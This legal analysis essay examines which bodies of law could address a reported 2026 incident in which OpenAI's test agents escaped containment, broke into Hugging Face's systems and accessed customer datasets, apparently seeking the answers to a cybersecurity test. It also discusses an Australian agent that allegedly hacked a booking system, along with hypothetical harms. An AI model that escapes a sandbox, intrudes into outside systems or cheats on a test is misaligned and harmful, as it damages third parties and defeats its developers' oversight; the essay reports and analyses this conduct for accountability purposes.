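In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets, apparently trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

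Consumer protection law produced a lawsuit within four months. California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition law, which did not require it to prove what Hugging Face had lost. The Attorney General argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also points out that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. That gap is strong evidence of deception only if OpenAI had suggested that its public list was complete.

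The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum total would be $400,000. The court orders California seeks, and its demand that OpenAI surrender any profits from the practices, are likely to matter more. Hugging Face would probably receive nothing, because restitution returns money that a company obtained improperly, and OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face.

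California also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld such a claim against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. It ordered them to pay for removing the hazard, and they later settled for $305 million. But lead paint was in thousands of homes, whereas a break-in at one company looks like a private wrong, so the state describes the attack as one of many and argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet.

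Hugging Face would have to sue to recover its own losses. Strict product liability is probably unavailable because OpenAI had not supplied the experimental models to anyone. The law firm Lowenstein notes that the other testing incidents disclosed that summer, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, also happened outside ordinary commercial use. Hugging Face could not rely on the EU's new directive either, because only individuals can claim compensation under it.

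The remaining option is negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful, so most claimants will have to prove careless testing, monitoring or safeguards. California's complaint would give Hugging Face a good start in proving such carelessness.

Hugging Face's losses may be a bigger obstacle. The California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue in negligence for the income they lost when residents moved away after the 2015 gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, because the gas had not damaged the businesses' property. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that tampering with its servers was property damage and that the cost of investigating and repairing them resulted from that damage.

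Critical infrastructure law offers limited help. California has said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In Europe, NIS2 might cover Hugging Face as a cloud provider, but then Hugging Face would have to report the attack within 24 hours, and OpenAI would not. The duty would fall on the victim because the law protects services from attack and leaves attackers to the police.

The EU AI Act might apply to OpenAI as the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, under which developers report serious cybersecurity breaches to the Commission's AI Office within five days. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. To apply the Act anyway, the AI Office would have to argue that the experimental models were versions of products OpenAI already sold, or that OpenAI's duty to manage systemic risks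 applies throughout a model's life. The AI Office gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, so OpenAI would probably also contest a fine for an attack in July.

Human rights law gives the victims only a weak claim, and it is against a state rather than the company that ran the test. People whose personal data were in the five datasets could invoke their right to privacy. Hugging Face could invoke the right to property, which the European Convention also grants to companies. Either would first have to go through the courts of a European state and then show that this state had failed to control a known danger. It is hard to say which European state should have supervised an American company's test. If the datasets did contain personal data, the GDPR would give the people affected a more direct claim.

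Arms control and export control seem not to apply, because no weapons treaty covers such agents and there is no sign that OpenAI exported anything that needed a licence. A foreign government might still have a complaint under general international law, since OpenAI's agents also entered foreign government databases containing health information. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it must have known about mines in its waters and had not warned the ships. A government could similarly argue that the United States now knows about these attacks and must try to prevent more. This argument would not help Hugging Face, because it is an American company.

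In the table, an asterisk marks an inference from the rules. Everything else is settled law or a known event.

| Question | Product safety | Human rights | Liability | Consumer protection | Critical infrastructure | Arms and export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What interest does the law protect? | Health, safety and rights | Privacy and property | The victim's person and property | Honest and fair business | Continuous essential services | Security between states |
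| What event triggers it? | A systemic risk or serious incident* | A state's failure to protect someone* | Damage to Hugging Face's property* | A deceptive or unfair practice | NIS2: a severe incident. SB 53: mainly death or injury | A banned weapon or unlicensed export, neither apparent here |
| Who is the duty-holder? | OpenAI* | A European state | OpenAI* | OpenAI | NIS2: Hugging Face.* SB 53: OpenAI | States and exporters |
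| What conduct does it require? | Reducing and reporting systemic risks | Regulating dangerous activities | Reasonable care in testing* | Truthful safety claims and fair practices | Security measures and prompt reports | Keeping treaties and obtaining licences |
| Who must prove what? | AI Office: that the Act covers an unreleased model* | Victim: that the state neglected a known danger* | Hugging Face: carelessness, cause and a loss the law compensates | State: the practice, but no individual loss | Authority: that the incident met the threshold | Another state: that the US ignored a known danger* |
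| Who enforces? | AI Office | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights | Hugging Face, in court | California; other states are investigating | Cybersecurity authorities; in California, the attorney general | Governments |
| What remedy follows? | Required changes and a fine of up to 3% of turnover* | A ruling against the state, sometimes compensation | Damages* | Court orders, penalties and surrender of profits, if California wins | Orders and fines, but no compensation | Protests or sanctions* |
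| Before or after harm, and how soon? | Both; fines possible since August 2026 | After; many years* | After; probably two years or more* | After; lawsuit within four months | Both; first report within 24 hours under NIS2* | Mostly before; no clear timetable |

### Computer-crime law and the Ninth Circuit

None of the six bodies of law treats the attack as a break-in, though that is the most obvious way to describe it. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission. If an OpenAI employee had deliberately broken into Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have a straightforward case. But OpenAI's staff set up a test of hacking ability, and no human decided to attack Hugging Face.

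Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this. One part of the law covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a capable model with reduced safeguards and some connection to the outside world could count as reckless. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking that involve AI, including AI agents.

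Recklessness in this provision concerns the damage, so the prosecutor must still prove that someone accessed the computer intentionally. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers in 1988. A court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris had intended the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents contained.

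On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser with an agent that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, but Perplexity let the agent continue without identifying itself. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order because Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of the hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

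The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Crocker (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF*, welcomes this as a common-sense reading of the law, which EFF had argued for. In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

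In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both made the agents and set them to work, so it cannot blame a customer. The Perplexity ruling also makes it harder to argue that the agents acted on their own and that nobody accessed anything. OpenAI is therefore the most likely "person" under the ruling, but intent is still missing, because OpenAI's staff did not choose Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's users choose to shop on Amazon.

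Hugging Face could also sue under the hacking law if the attack cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the break-in. It would face the same problem with intent. The law also bars suits over the negligent design of software, and OpenAI could argue that this covers faulty containment.

### The Senate proposal

Hawley, a Republican, proposed to close this gap on 30 September 2026 at a hearing of the Senate homeland security subcommittee he chairs. Researchers and legal experts testified about rogue agents and developers' liability, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents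 criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

The bill's supporters argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Victims would also not have to argue about who gained access. The bill's prospects are uncertain because Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

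The civil part is easier to defend than the criminal part. A company can owe damages for harm it did not intend, as makers of defective cars have since the 1960s, but criminal punishment normally requires a guilty state of mind. The threat of prosecution could also discourage voluntary disclosure. Anthropic might have been slower to search its old test records if each discovery could have led to charges. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting companies that report an incident promptly.

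The bill would also have to divide responsibility between an AI system's developer and its operator. OpenAI was both in July, but in an Australian case that Axios describes, a customer asked an AI agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, although the customer had not asked for a hack and the developer had not chosen the target. If both were fully liable, people might hesitate to use agents for ordinary errands.

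### An injured child

Suppose OpenAI's agents had also altered an AI model stored on Hugging Face. A small company used that model in a diabetes app, and the app told a ten-year-old to take too much insulin. The child survived with brain damage.

Liability law would then be the most useful, because the child needs money for a lifetime of care. Because the child was physically injured, the parents would not face the obstacle that Hugging Face faces in recovering purely financial losses. They could sue the app's maker for selling a defective product and OpenAI for negligence. They might not need to explain how the agents worked. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. The parents could ask a court to infer fault in the same way from the agents' escape from a test, although OpenAI would argue that it could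 not have foreseen an insulin overdose.

Suppose a California jury awarded the child $2 million for care and $1 million for pain and suffering, and found OpenAI 70% responsible and the app's maker 30%. If the app's maker went bankrupt, OpenAI would have to pay the full $2 million for care, because California makes each defendant liable for all of a victim's financial losses. OpenAI would pay only its own share of the award for pain and suffering, $700,000, so the child would receive $2.7 million in total. The child could also sue years after the injury, because California's two-year limit for injury claims normally starts only when a child turns 18.

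California's consumer protection suit might lead to safer tests but would not compensate the child. SB 53 would be more useful than it was in July, because it requires developers to report a loss of control that causes bodily injury. But OpenAI might not discover the injury for months if nobody connected the overdose with the altered model.

### A power cut

Suppose the agents had instead shut down a power company's control system and left 200,000 homes without electricity for a day. Infrastructure law would be the most useful at first, because other power companies would need to know immediately whether the agents could reach them. American grid operators must already report a disruptive cyberattack within an hour of confirming it, while NIS2 allows 24 hours.

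The power company would file these reports. Under SB 53, OpenAI might not have to report anything if the power cut caused only financial losses. If someone fell on a dark staircase and broke a hip, OpenAI might have to report the attack.

Compensation would be much harder to obtain here than in the injured child's case. Shops that lost a day's sales would face the Aliso Canyon rule. Courts have also often protected power companies from customers' claims. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that a tenant who fell on the stairs of an apartment building during the 1977 blackout could not sue the power company, because the landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. A similar tenant today might have a better claim against OpenAI, but would have to persuade a court that a developer owes a duty to everyone who depends on the grid.

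Prosecutors might also take more interest. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) quotes a report saying that an attack on critical infrastructure could be easier to prosecute, because it would cause more disruption than copying data from a company. The damage would also be easier to prove. But under current hacking law, prosecutors would still have to show that a person intended to access the power company's computers.
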